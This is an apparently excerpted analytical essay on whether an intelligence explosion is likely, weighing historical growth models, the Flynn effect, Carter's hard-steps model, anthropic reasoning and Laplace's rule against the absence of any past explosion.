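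The ancient figures are a more serious problem. Roodman's value for 10,000 BCE is a guess of four million people multiplied by $400, an estimate of what one person needed to survive for a year. Until about 1800, most of the growth in output is growth in population, so the two series are not independent evidence. The population estimates also differ. Kremer's source has 170 million people in the year 1, while *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) uses 231 million. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of Kremer's early figures, acknowledged that a few of their numbers were guesses.

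Kremer argues that random errors in the population estimates would tend to hide the pattern of larger populations growing faster. If an estimate is too low, growth from that date looks too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. Errors that follow from a historian's theory would be worse, but McEvedy and Jones believed that population rose in bursts and then levelled off, so their theory would bias the estimates against Kremer's model.

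Population growth rose from an average of less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BCE to about 2 percent in the 1960s, and no plausible error could account for a difference that large. How it rose between those dates is much less certain. In 2020 the researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that the data cannot distinguish a smooth acceleration over thousands of years from slow growth followed by one abrupt change.

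### Hanson's three modes

The economist Robin Hanson reads the same history as a series of steady exponentials, each far faster than the last. These are the rounded figures he gave in 2008:

| Growth mode | Began about | World economy doubled every |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 2 million years ago | 250,000 years |
| Farming | 10,000 years ago | 900 years |
| Industry | 200 years ago | 15 years |

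Farming sped up economic growth about 280-fold, and industry sped it up another 60-fold. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. Hanson suggested that machine intelligence might cause such a jump, but two past jumps are little evidence for predicting a third.

In Kremer's model, growth keeps speeding up as the population gets larger. In Hanson's account, growth speeds up only through rare changes in how people live. Within a mode it does not speed up, so hunters could multiply for two million years without their doubling time getting shorter. The difference matters for forecasting because forecasters can partly extrapolate a smooth curve but would have little warning of a new mode.

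Parts of a system often improve one another for a while. For example, better tools help people make even better tools. Hanson has remarked that bursts of such mutual improvement have lasted at most three times in history. Most feedback loops run out of easy gains early, so finding one is not enough to predict explosive growth.

### Techniques that people lost

Culture can also shrink. The sea cut Tasmania off from Australia more than 10,000 years ago. Its people once made bone tools and ate fish, but archaeologists find little sign of either after about 3,500 years ago.

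In 2004 the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that the population had become too small to maintain difficult skills. In his model, learners try to copy the most skilled person. Most of them do worse than their teacher, but a few do better through luck or insight, and a larger group is more likely to include one of these. The average skill changes each generation by

−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

α measures how far a typical copy falls short, β measures how much copies vary, and N is the number of learners. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). A fairly easy skill with α/β equal to 7 requires about 620 learners, while a harder one with α/β equal to 9 requires about 4,550. An island of around 4,000 people could therefore keep improving the first skill while losing the second, with no change in anyone's brain.

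Critics have questioned the model and the Tasmanian case. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends more on the risks of their environment than on population size. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in small societies mostly learn from parents and others close to them, and rarely from the best performer in the whole population. Tasmanians may also have given up fishing because hunting seals and other game was a better use of their time. Kremer notes that they probably invented a simple boat about 4,000 years ago, which doesn't fit a general decline.

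Henrich's mechanism has some support from outside Tasmania. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that among ten Pacific island societies, those with larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools and more complex ones. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 players learn to make virtual arrowheads and fishing nets, and the larger groups were better at preserving the difficult net design. The experiment shows that group size can matter, but not that it caused the losses in Tasmania. Under either explanation, accumulated knowledge doesn't grow automatically, because people have to keep relearning it and finding it worth the trouble.

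### A century of rising test scores

Culture may also have improved individual thinking. Over the twentieth century, intelligence test scores rose steadily in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and found an average gain of about 2.8 IQ points per decade. That is nearly 30 points in a century, a rise much too fast for genetic change to explain.

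Taken literally, the trend would put the average person of 1910 at an IQ of about 70 by recent standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. Flynn rejected that conclusion. He thought schooling and modern work had trained people in the abstract classification that the tests reward. Gains were larger on puzzles with unfamiliar shapes than on tests of knowledge, so abilities don't seem to have improved equally.

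Flynn and the economist William Dickens suggested in 2001 that feedback had enlarged the gains in IQ scores. Someone who gets slightly better at reasoning seeks out more demanding work and company, which improves their reasoning further and raises the standard for everyone around them. If so, the growth was self-driven, but it was roughly linear and later stopped in some places.

In Norway, scores on military tests rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg showed in 2018 that both trends also appear between brothers, so the cause must be environmental. In the United States, Elizabeth Dworak and colleagues found that scores on several kinds of reasoning fell between 2006 and 2018, while scores for mentally rotating objects rose. Researchers still disagree about the causes of these declines.

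### Is civilization's progress linear?

Chollet uses the history of culture to argue against an intelligence explosion. In the essay that MIRI quotes, he writes that civilization's self-improving loop has produced only "measurably linear progress" in solving problems. He gives physics as an example, arguing that it advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century. When one part of a system improves, others become bottlenecks. For example, as knowledge grows, researchers need longer training and specialize more narrowly. He expects smarter machines to be slowed in the same way, because they would be part of the same loop.

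Yudkowsky replied that the claim that real systems can't grow exponentially is "refuted by a single glance at world GDP". He argued that output keeps growing because people keep finding ways around bottlenecks; otherwise the economy would have stalled when it ran short of wheat in 1200. He broadly accepted that recent scientific progress looks linear, but blamed badly run human institutions and perhaps a shortage of physics left to discover. He also pointed out that every newborn has to learn from scratch, whereas a program can copy what another has learned.

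In the reply, Yudkowsky guessed that if AI researchers could think 1,000 times faster but had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be 50 times faster. He guessed that giving today's researchers computers 1,000 times faster would speed up their work fivefold at most. He accepts the point that bottlenecks absorb much of any improvement, but disagrees with Chollet's conclusion that better brains would make no real difference.

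World output is good evidence against a general rule that feedback produces only linear growth. It is weaker evidence about problem-solving, because output also rises when more people do the same work. Chollet's claim about physics is more directly about problem-solving, but nobody has a scale for adding up discoveries. Notable contributions can be counted, and *Complexity and technological evolution* cites a study by Lehman in which outstanding contributions to eleven academic fields grew exponentially. The paper denies, however, that such counts show technology becoming more complex.

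In 2020 Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated that keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips improved exponentially, as Yudkowsky's argument requires, but each researcher contributed much less, as Chollet's predicts. The number of researchers can't keep multiplying like this if they have to come from a human population that is levelling off. Machines that do research would remove that limit, but neither side can tell from history how much faster progress would then be.

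### Intelligence or organisation?

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that intelligence explosions have already happened several times. Each one, they write, was the appearance of a larger social unit that could think, "not an upgrade to individual cognitive hardware". Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language then let people build on existing knowledge without having to rediscover it. Writing, law and bureaucracy allowed institutions to coordinate over periods longer than a human life. Evans and colleagues expect the next explosion to come from societies of people and AI agents, and think a single machine is unlikely to produce it.

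The early part of this account fits the evidence poorly. Hominin brains tripled in size, which certainly improved individual hardware, and primate brain size is more consistently related to diet than to social life. The account fits the past 10,000 years much better, because societies became far more powerful without larger brains. Even then, "explosion" overstates the speed of changes that took centuries to spread. By Hanson's figures, farming economies doubled about once every 900 years.

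Whether this was growth in intelligence depends on whether a group can be intelligent. Evans and colleagues describe a Sumerian scribe who recorded grain without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They conclude that the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe. But a system that only tracks grain solves one kind of problem in one setting, so under the definition used here it is less intelligent than the scribe, who could also raise children, settle quarrels and find the way home. A city with courts, canals and workshops is a better candidate for an intelligent group, because it can handle many problems that none of its members could handle alone.

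One way to separate the two is to keep the members the same and change only how they work together. If the group can then solve a wider range of problems, organisation has made it more intelligent. In 2010 Anita Woolley and colleagues gave small groups a variety of tasks and found that groups that did well on one tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on IQ tests. Members' average intelligence predicted a group's overall performance only weakly, while taking turns in conversation predicted it better. In 2017 Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found instead that members' IQ accounted for most of a group's success. How much organisation adds is therefore uncertain even for small groups, and nobody has run a comparable test on a civilization.

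## Whether human-level intelligence is easy to reach

Civilization could not begin until natural selection had produced human brains. That happened at least once, but it doesn't show whether humans were a likely result of evolution on a planet like ours or an extraordinary fluke.

### Four meanings of "reachable"

Someone who calls human-level intelligence reachable may be making any of four claims:

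- It is physically possible.
- A blind search, one without plan or foresight, can find it.
- A blind search is likely to find it, given a planet like Earth and a few billion years.
- Something well above the human level can be found too.

Our existence proves the first two claims. A human brain is a physical object that runs on about 16 watts, and it evolved by natural selection, without a plan. Neither fact shows that evolution was likely to produce it. If someone shuffles a pack of cards and every suit comes out in order, we know that shuffling can produce that result, but we shouldn't expect to see it again. No biological example supports the claim about levels above ours.

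### From evolution to machines

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the 1970s onwards that evolution's success should encourage engineers. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy things could fly long before people built aircraft, and intelligent animals show that physical systems can think. In 2010 David Chalmers stated the argument as two premises: that evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and that if evolution can do this, people can probably produce human-level artificial intelligence before long.

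Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, broke this into smaller steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, then producing it is not hard for evolution.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

"Not hard" here means that human-level intelligence develops on most planets that have life. At the opposite, hypothetical extreme, workable designs are so rare that only one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ ever produces one.

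Nobody in this debate disputes premise 1, and Shulman and Bostrom grant premise 4. To accept premise 3, we need a reason from outside biology to think that engineers are good at this kind of problem, and anyone confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument. The history of life could support or undermine only premise 2.

Another version of the argument replaces the engineers' cleverness with brute force, on the assumption that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat evolution's search. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast they would have to be. They multiplied 10¹⁹ living insects by 100,000 neurons each to get 10²⁴ neurons, then added a factor of ten for all other animals. Simulating 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution, and finishing within one year, would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how much detail each neuron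 needs. (Their own inputs put the lower end nearer 10³⁴, because even their simplest model needs about one operation per second for each neuron.)

The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, so reaching even 10³¹ would have taken a century at that rate. A designer could greatly reduce the computation needed by leaving out wasteful parts of evolution, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, or mutations that always kill. But Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce it by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

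The estimate is now mostly of historical interest. Engineers built today's AI systems largely by training networks on text that people had written, which gave the systems many of the products of evolution and culture without repeating the search that produced them. Their success supports Moravec's optimism about engineers, but it is not evidence of how likely evolution was to produce people.

### Why our own existence is weak evidence

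Suppose there are two universes, each with 10²¹ planets that have life. In the first, intelligent species arise on one of these planets in ten, so there are 10²⁰ such species. In the second, they arise on one in a trillion, so there are a billion. Every intelligent species in both universes will find that its own planet produced intelligence. Scientists who conclude from this that intelligence must evolve easily will be right in the first universe and badly wrong in the second, even though they have the same evidence.

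This is an observation selection effect, and the physicist Brandon Carter described it in 1983. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) sets out his argument for the origin of life in terms of probability. Observers are certain to find life on their own planet whether life starts easily or not, so the evidence has a probability of 1 on both hypotheses. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(easy | life here) = P(easy) ÷ [P(easy) + P(hard)] = P(easy)

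The probability that life starts easily is the same after the observation as before it.

Daniel Whitmire rejects this reasoning in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026). He argues that we should ask how probable the evidence was before it came about, because otherwise a fact we already know could never support any theory. By his approach, the chance that Earth would produce intelligence was one in ten in the easy universe and one in a trillion in the hard one, so finding that it did favours the easy universe by 100 billion to one.

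Carter treats us like readers of a newspaper that interviews only lottery winners. They learn nothing about the odds from seeing a winner in it. Whitmire treats us like a woman who wins with the only ticket she ever bought, and who has good reason to suspect that the odds were better than she had thought. The comparison with the woman is imperfect because she would have been around to notice if she had lost, while nobody would have been around to notice if Earth had failed to produce observers.

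### Rules for reasoning about observers

Philosophers have tried to settle the matter with general rules. The self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in some reference class, such as all intelligent beings. The self-indication assumption is that you should also favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, other things being equal.

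Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You are one of these people, and you then learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. With self-sampling alone, heads and tails are equally likely before you see your room number. A number from one to ten is certain after heads but has only a 1 percent chance after tails, so seeing one raises the probability of heads to 100/101. With self-indication added, tails starts out 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the low room number cancels this difference exactly, so heads and tails end up equally likely.

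In the two universes, self-sampling doesn't change the odds, as in Carter's argument, provided the reference class contains only intelligent species. Self-indication favours the universe with more observers by 100 billion to one. That would rescue premise 2 with almost no evidence from biology, which many people find suspicious. Even if all other evidence favoured Shulman and Bostrom's extreme version of hard intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, someone who accepted self-indication should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it was false. They should also be certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like them, if they initially gave that any probability above zero.

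Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule that avoids this result. They multiply the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists by the probability that you would be picked at random from all observers. If there are N observers, and each has a tiny chance ε of having your memories, the result is

Nε × 1/N = ε

The number of observers cancels out, so the rule doesn't automatically favor a crowded universe. It also leaves the odds between our two universes unchanged.

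One problem with self-sampling is that the answer can depend on which reference class you choose. Brewer and colleagues argue that any class will do if it is large enough for the question. In their example, a woman born in Wales doesn't know the population of any country. Her birthplace should raise her probability that Wales has more people than the United States from 1/2 to 3/4. Widening the class to include all of Britain and North America doesn't change this result. They support their claim with examples and leave the formal theory for later work.

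No rule has won general acceptance. Anyone who doubts self-indication has to look for evidence that observers weren't bound to find.

### What crows and octopuses add

Observers are bound to find intelligence, and everything it required, among their own ancestors, but not in any other lineage. Shulman and Bostrom use echolocation as an example. Suppose it evolves on either 1 percent of planets with observers or all of them, and the two possibilities seem equally likely at first. People could have evolved without bats, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second possibility 100 times as likely as the first.

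The same reasoning applies to crows, parrots, elephants and octopuses, which became good problem-solvers independently of us. If getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's abilities had required extreme luck, we would expect only our own lineage to have done it. Several separate lineages did, so this part of the path to human-level intelligence was probably not very hard on Earth.

These animals could still have shared some lucky advantages. They all live on the same planet, and their common ancestors already had neurons, which might have been extremely difficult to evolve. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had.

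The animals may also have evolved their abilities in ways that can't lead to greater intelligence. A chess program can beat any person at chess, but making it larger wouldn't turn it into a general intelligence, and an octopus's brain might have a similar limitation. Finally, we can learn little from these cases about the gap between a crow's intelligence and a person's, which only one surviving lineage has crossed.

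### Carter's hard steps

Carter thought the timing of our arrival was also informative. People appeared about 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, and the brightening Sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable for complex life in roughly another billion. Evolution and the ageing of stars are different processes, so there is no obvious reason to expect them to take similar amounts of time.

Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligence usually evolves much faster than stars age, we should have appeared when Earth was much younger. If it usually takes about as long as a star lasts, the similarity between the two timescales is an unexplained coincidence. If it usually takes far longer, most planets become uninhabitable before it appears. On the few where it appears in time, it would often do so late in the planet's habitable life, as it did on Earth. He concluded that intelligent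 life is very rare.

His model divides the path to intelligence into steps. A hard step has a small, constant chance of happening each year, so small that the expected wait is longer than the planet stays habitable. If we know that a single hard step did happen within the habitable window, it is about equally likely to have happened at any time in it. If n hard steps all happened, their dates are like n points dropped at random into the window and then put in order. The points cut the window into n + 1 pieces that have the same average length, and the last piece is the time left over:

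expected time left = T ÷ (n + 1)

where T is the length of the window. If T is 5.5 billion years and 1 billion are left, n + 1 is 5.5, which suggests four or five hard steps. One planet gives only a rough answer, as the chance of having at least a billion years to spare shows.

| Hard steps | Expected time left (billion years) | Chance of at least 1 billion years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 82% |
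| 2 | 1.83 | 67% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 45% |
| 5 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 13% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 2% |

Twenty hard steps fit badly, but anything from one to seven is plausible. Zero is also possible, because the formula assumes that there are hard steps and so can't rule out that there are none. Carter first proposed one or two, when he thought life on Earth had about 5 billion years left. After climate models lowered that estimate, he raised the number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

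How long a step took in our past doesn't show how hard it was. Robin Hanson explains this with a burglar who has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, so almost every burglar fails. For the few who succeed, the three hardest locks take about the same time, typically 0.2 to 0.3 hours each. Replacing one of these with a lock that takes a million years on average would make success far rarer but hardly change these times.

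The model makes hard steps unlikely to fall close together. If the last of five hard steps happened just now, the chance that another of the five fell within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is about 0.5 percent. The growth of the hominin brain in that time therefore probably included at most one hard step, and ordinary selection has to explain the rest.

That matters for machines, because engineers don't have to repeat every step. If the hard steps were the origin of life and of complex cells, engineers can skip them, since they already have computers and electricity. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the hidden difficulty most relevant to engineers would lie in neurons themselves or in the gap between the abilities of clever animals and our own.

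The model treats each completed step as permanent. If asteroid impacts and other disasters can undo steps, the planets that complete them all will tend to be those where the steps came in quick succession. Carter's formula could then give too low a number. *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* develops this possibility. Shulman and Bostrom think the correction is small at plausible rates of disaster.

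### How rare the fossil dates make us

In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) chose up to four transitions and estimated how long each would take on an average planet, rather than counting hard steps. The transitions were the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence.

They assumed that each transition has a constant chance of happening once the previous one is complete. They had no good estimate of the expected waits, so they gave equal probability to every order of magnitude from a few minutes to 10¹⁹ years. They then updated these probabilities using the fossil dates, correcting for the fact that observers can exist only where every transition finished in time.

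The table shows their results for three transitions, with life starting 3.8 billion years ago, complex cells 1.8 billion years ago and intelligence now.

| Chance that all three happen while Earth is habitable | Probability before using the dates | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 100 | 27% | 0.2% |
| More than 1 in a trillion | 51% | 6% |
| More than 1 in 10²⁴ | 84% | 30% |

The dates are strong evidence against short expected waits, since a transition that usually takes a million years should not have taken a billion. But they are little evidence against long ones, because observers who couldn't exist without a transition will find that it happened, however unlikely it was. Beyond a certain length, all expected waits fit the dates equally well.

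The conclusion that intelligence is astronomically rare comes largely from the range of expected waits that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues initially allowed for evolutionary transitions. Fossil dates can't distinguish an expected wait of 100 billion years from one of 10¹⁹ years. If no transition had an expected wait of more than about 40 billion years, there would be a 10 percent probability that a planet like Earth has a better than one in ten chance of evolving intelligence. They consider such a limit unrealistic because a transition might need a rare combination of many separate changes, but that is a judgement about biochemistry that the dates neither support nor contradict.

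Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they would change their minds about life being extremely hard to start if we found a second, unrelated origin of life, or evidence that life began within 5 million years of Earth becoming habitable. Life did appear early, but Brewer and colleagues agree that it could still be rare. Multicellular life has evolved more than 40 times, so it can't be astronomically unlikely once complex cells exist. Accepting the self-indication assumption would reverse Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' result.

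The model also leads to a prediction that astronomers may be able to test. Small red stars can shine for a trillion years, which gives hard steps far more time to happen. If their planets were as suitable as Earth, intelligent life would be between 10,000 and 10 billion times as likely to arise there, and it would be odd for us to orbit a star like the Sun. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore predict that planets around red stars are at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life.

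### Was evolution waiting for oxygen?

Carter saw no particular reason why intelligence should have been delayed if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, reply that there are several geological reasons for a delay. For most of its history, Earth could not have supported people.

Oxygen is the main example. Judging from the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably contained that much only for about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of Earth's history. An open fire needs about 88 percent of today's level, so a species that depended on fire could not have appeared much earlier either. Complex cells and animals need less oxygen, but for the first half of Earth's history the air had almost none. In this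 account, humans appeared late because the conditions we need took so long to develop, and intelligence may have evolved fairly quickly once those conditions existed.

Supporters of hard steps also point out that the most popular candidates each seem to have happened only once. These are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for this pattern.

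The first group to evolve something new may prevent others from doing the same. Early photosynthetic bacteria could have outcompeted later rivals before those rivals became efficient. Once oxygen built up in the air, it would have destroyed the conditions life needed to start again. Similarly, several hominin species may have been approaching human-like intelligence when one of them displaced the rest.

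The other explanation is that repeated origins happened but left no trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had independently done much the same thing between 140 and 90 million years ago. Only three of its photosynthetic species are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of them.

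Mills and colleagues show that late arrival and uniqueness could each have other causes, though they don't claim to have disproved hard steps. Their own account also needs the environmental changes to be likely. If a rise in oxygen like Earth's is rare, human-level intelligence is still improbable, but because of geology rather than biology.

### Hanson's objections

Hanson's response, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, accepts that any single transition might have been delayed until the environment allowed it, but argues that this leaves several facts unexplained. The major transitions are spread fairly evenly through Earth's history, and the typical gap between them is close to the time that life has left. Hard steps would make these two lengths of time similar, and he thinks the match would be a remarkable coincidence without them.

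The even spacing is weaker evidence for hard steps than it seems. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between the five popular candidates average 0.84 billion years, with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. Carter's model makes gaps equal only on average. Five points placed at random in 5.5 billion years would usually leave gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion, so the observed spacing is more regular than hard steps would normally produce. Some of the regularity may come from how people chose the candidates, since Hanson and others had proposed even spacing as a test for them. The match with the time left is better evidence, although it rests on a single number, which climate models still put anywhere from 1 to 1.9 billion years.

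Hanson's other objection is that we see no sign of alien civilizations. If every transition on Earth was likely, the galaxy should contain many civilizations, and some should have spread far enough for us to notice. He calls whatever prevents this the Great Filter, and estimates that a civilization that visibly expands through space arises only about once per million galaxies. If hard steps in our past are not the barrier, at least one enormous barrier must lie elsewhere, possibly in our future.

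Mills and colleagues point out that most people who search for alien signals don't find the silence puzzling, because they have examined so little of the sky. The published version of their paper also discusses features that a planet either has from the start or never gets, such as the right mass and chemical composition. Hanson replied in February 2025 that Mills and colleagues seem to give these features only a modest role. If so, a very large barrier would still have to lie between humanity today and a visible, expanding civilization.

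The dispute remains open. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) treats the genetic code and symbolic language as the critical bottlenecks, a pair close to Carter's original two hard steps. Observations of distant planets could eventually help settle the question. If oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on old, Earth-like planets, the steps that led to Earth's atmosphere were probably not very hard. If astronomers find signs of life but almost never oxygen, one of the barriers probably lies between simple life and an oxygen-rich atmosphere.

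### Was the last stage probable?

Even if complex cells were a fluke, human-level intelligence might be likely on any planet that has animals. The timing partly supports this. The eight lineages of clever, social tool users all appeared in roughly the past 100 million years, and one of them then reached cumulative culture in under 10 million years.

If that final stage were a hard step, it could have come at any time while Earth still had suitable animals. Suppose tool-using social animals have existed for 100 million years and could survive for another billion. A hard step would then have only about a 9 percent chance of happening as early as it did. This figure already allows for the selection effect, because it is conditional on the step having happened. The result is moderate evidence that going from a clever ape to a person was not extremely improbable.

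If the number of species has grown exponentially, the chance of human-like intelligence evolving would have risen gradually over hundreds of millions of years, instead of staying constant as Carter's model assumes. Such intelligence would then mainly require time, and several living groups could evolve it in the next 10 to 100 million years.

Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, reaches the opposite conclusion. He criticises the idea that there is a niche for human-like intelligence and that other species will move into it if we leave it empty. He calls this the Planet of the Apes hypothesis, after the film in which other apes take over once human civilization has collapsed.

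Lineweaver thinks people believe that evolution favours high intelligence because they chose to measure the trait in which humans are extreme. An elephant could choose the ratio of nose length to body length, trace it back through its ancestors and find that it had been increasing for 200 million years. That would not show that evolution favours long noses. Similarly, outside the line that leads to humans, relative brain size rose in a few groups, including dolphins and birds, but stayed roughly the same in most.

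He adds that if human-like intelligence were so useful, it should have evolved separately on isolated continents, and it did not. His test of human-like intelligence is the ability to build a radio telescope, which dolphins have not done despite having had large brains for about 20 million years. Inference's *A Lonely Universe* makes the related point that the transitions nearest the tips of the tree of life are the most recent, specific and uncommon.

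The elephant comparison is a good reason to doubt that the fossil record shows a general drive towards intelligence. But it doesn't show that intelligence is improbable, because a rare trait can still be likely to evolve somewhere among millions of species. If only one lineage has to succeed, it doesn't matter much that most never changed.

The telescope test is harder to defend. By that standard, no human society had human-like intelligence before the 1930s, although people's brains were the same as ours. The test measures what a society has accumulated. A dolphin might fail it however clever it was, because it has no hands and can't light a fire under water.

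Lineweaver's strongest evidence is that human-like intelligence has arisen only once, but a selection effect weakens this too. The first species to reach that level will find that none came before it. If it spreads across the planet, as we did, it may prevent any other species from reaching the same level. We should therefore expect to be alone at our level whether the last stage was easy or hard.

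The seven other clever lineages are better evidence, because we could have existed whatever they did. None of them developed open-ended cumulative culture, although some have had tens of millions of years to do so. The last stage is therefore unlikely to be quick or automatic. It could still be fairly probable over a billion years and many lineages, since an event with a 1 percent chance per million years is almost certain to happen within 500 million years.

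His other main objection is that clever animals inherited the same genetic tools. This matters most for life on other planets, which would not share that inheritance, so the eight origins on Earth are not eight independent tests of how easily intelligence evolves elsewhere. On Earth, though, animals already had these tools, which made high intelligence easier to reach again.

### Levels above the human one

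No animal is known to have been more intelligent than people, but that is weak evidence that nothing could be. If intelligence rises gradually in a lineage, the first species able to build a civilization will probably do so long before it evolves much further. People went from farming to computers in about 10,000 years, or 400 generations. At the average rate of hominin brain growth, brains would have grown by less than half a percent in that time. A species that has only just become able to ask about higher intelligence should therefore expect to find no example of it on its own planet, whether it is easy to reach, hard to reach or impossible.

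## The argument that an intelligence explosion is unlikely because none has happened

Nothing in the history of life resembles the explosion that Good predicted. The case for treating this as evidence against a future explosion has three premises:

1. In four billion years, no growth of intelligence was at once fast, self-driven and unbounded.
2. That history is a fair sample of the ways in which intelligence can grow.
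3. Anything absent from a large, fair sample is improbable.

Few writers defend all three together. Chollet relies on the number of human brains, while El Louadi relies on the years of AI research and does not appeal to evolution. El Louadi argues that sixty years without an explosion should make us more sceptical that one is coming soon. He reports that in every experiment designed to test self-improvement, systems improved for a round or two and then levelled off, and that people invented every major new AI design between 2023 and 2025. The argument is strongest when it combines both histories, because neither undirected evolution nor deliberate engineering had produced an explosion.

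### Has nothing like it happened?

The first premise, as written, is too easy to satisfy, because no finite history can show unbounded growth. A fairer premise is that intelligence has never multiplied many times over within a human lifetime through a process that kept speeding itself up.

That version also seems true of everything before modern AI. Hominin brains grew far too slowly. The loop between population and ideas came closer, but it slowed after the 1960s.

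However, the absence of a past intelligence explosion on Earth is weaker evidence because of an observation selection effect. If an earlier species had built machines that improved themselves and took over the planet, humans would probably never have evolved. We should therefore expect to find no such takeover in Earth's past, however likely one was. The lack of visible alien machines doesn't have this problem, but it is equally strong evidence against every kind of civilization that spreads through space, whether or not it had an intelligence explosion.

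### Is the history of life a fair sample?

By 1940, Earth had gone four and a half billion years without a nuclear explosion. That didn't show what would happen once somebody purified enough uranium for a bomb, which nobody had yet done. Uranium deposits at Oklo, in Gabon, had sustained a natural nuclear chain reaction about two billion years ago, and it ran on and off for hundreds of thousands of years without exploding. The reaction needed water to slow its neutrons, so it shut down whenever it boiled the water away.

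The history of life has a similar gap. No animal could inspect the design of its own brain, change it and test the result, whereas engineers can copy, alter and rerun an AI system. Generation time also limits the speed of inherited change, and by Ord's theorem this limit rules out singular growth in any species.

Suppose one person believes that machines able to design better machines would almost always cause an intelligence explosion, and another believes they never would. Both would expect no explosion in four billion years without such machines. The absence of an explosion has a probability of 1 on either view, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

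The absence of a past intelligence explosion does count against the belief that high intelligence alone is enough to cause one. People have had brains of about modern size for 300,000 years and spent nearly all of that time without writing. Human-level intelligence doesn't lead to an explosion when the people who have it can't redesign their own brains.

A sceptic can improve the sample by looking at feedback loops in general. Population growth fed on itself until richer people had smaller families, and IQ scores rose for decades before stalling in some countries. Every such loop that has run long enough has slowed. This is a good reason to expect self-improving AI to slow down too, but not to expect it to slow down early. World population, for example, has grown about 2,000-fold over the past 12,000 years and is still growing.

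### How many trials have there been?

Even a fair sample has to be large. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a simple rule for estimating the chance of an event from how often it has happened so far:

chance on the next trial = (successes + 1) ÷ (trials + 2)

The rule starts from the assumption that every value of the unknown chance, p, is equally likely. After n failures, each value gets a weight of (1 − p)^n, the probability that it would have produced n failures in a row. The average value of p is then

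1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

The middle column of the table applies Laplace's rule to four ways of counting trials, with no successes in any of them. The last column is for someone who starts out thinking the chance is 1 in 100, as if they already knew of 98 failures.

| What counts as a trial | Laplace's rule | Starting from 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing so far | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
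| Humans alone | 1 in 3 | 1 in 101 |
| The eight lineages of social tool users | 1 in 10 | 1 in 108 |
| Every person ever born, about 117 billion | 1 in 117 billion | 1 in 117 billion |

Every row uses the same facts, so the probability falls from even odds to practically zero only because the definition of a trial changes.

An intelligence is a real trial of whether intelligence can explode only if it has some means of improving its own machinery or building a better successor. Crows, octopuses and nearly all of the 117 billion people who have ever lived had no such means. The people also had similar brains, so their failures aren't independent. Humanity as a whole is the best candidate, but its trial hasn't finished, so it is too early to count it as a failure.

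That leaves no completed trials, so Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1 in 2. This is only the assumption the rule starts with, not evidence that an explosion is likely. Someone who started from 1 in 100 would still be at 1 in 100, and counting all eight lineages would barely change their estimate.

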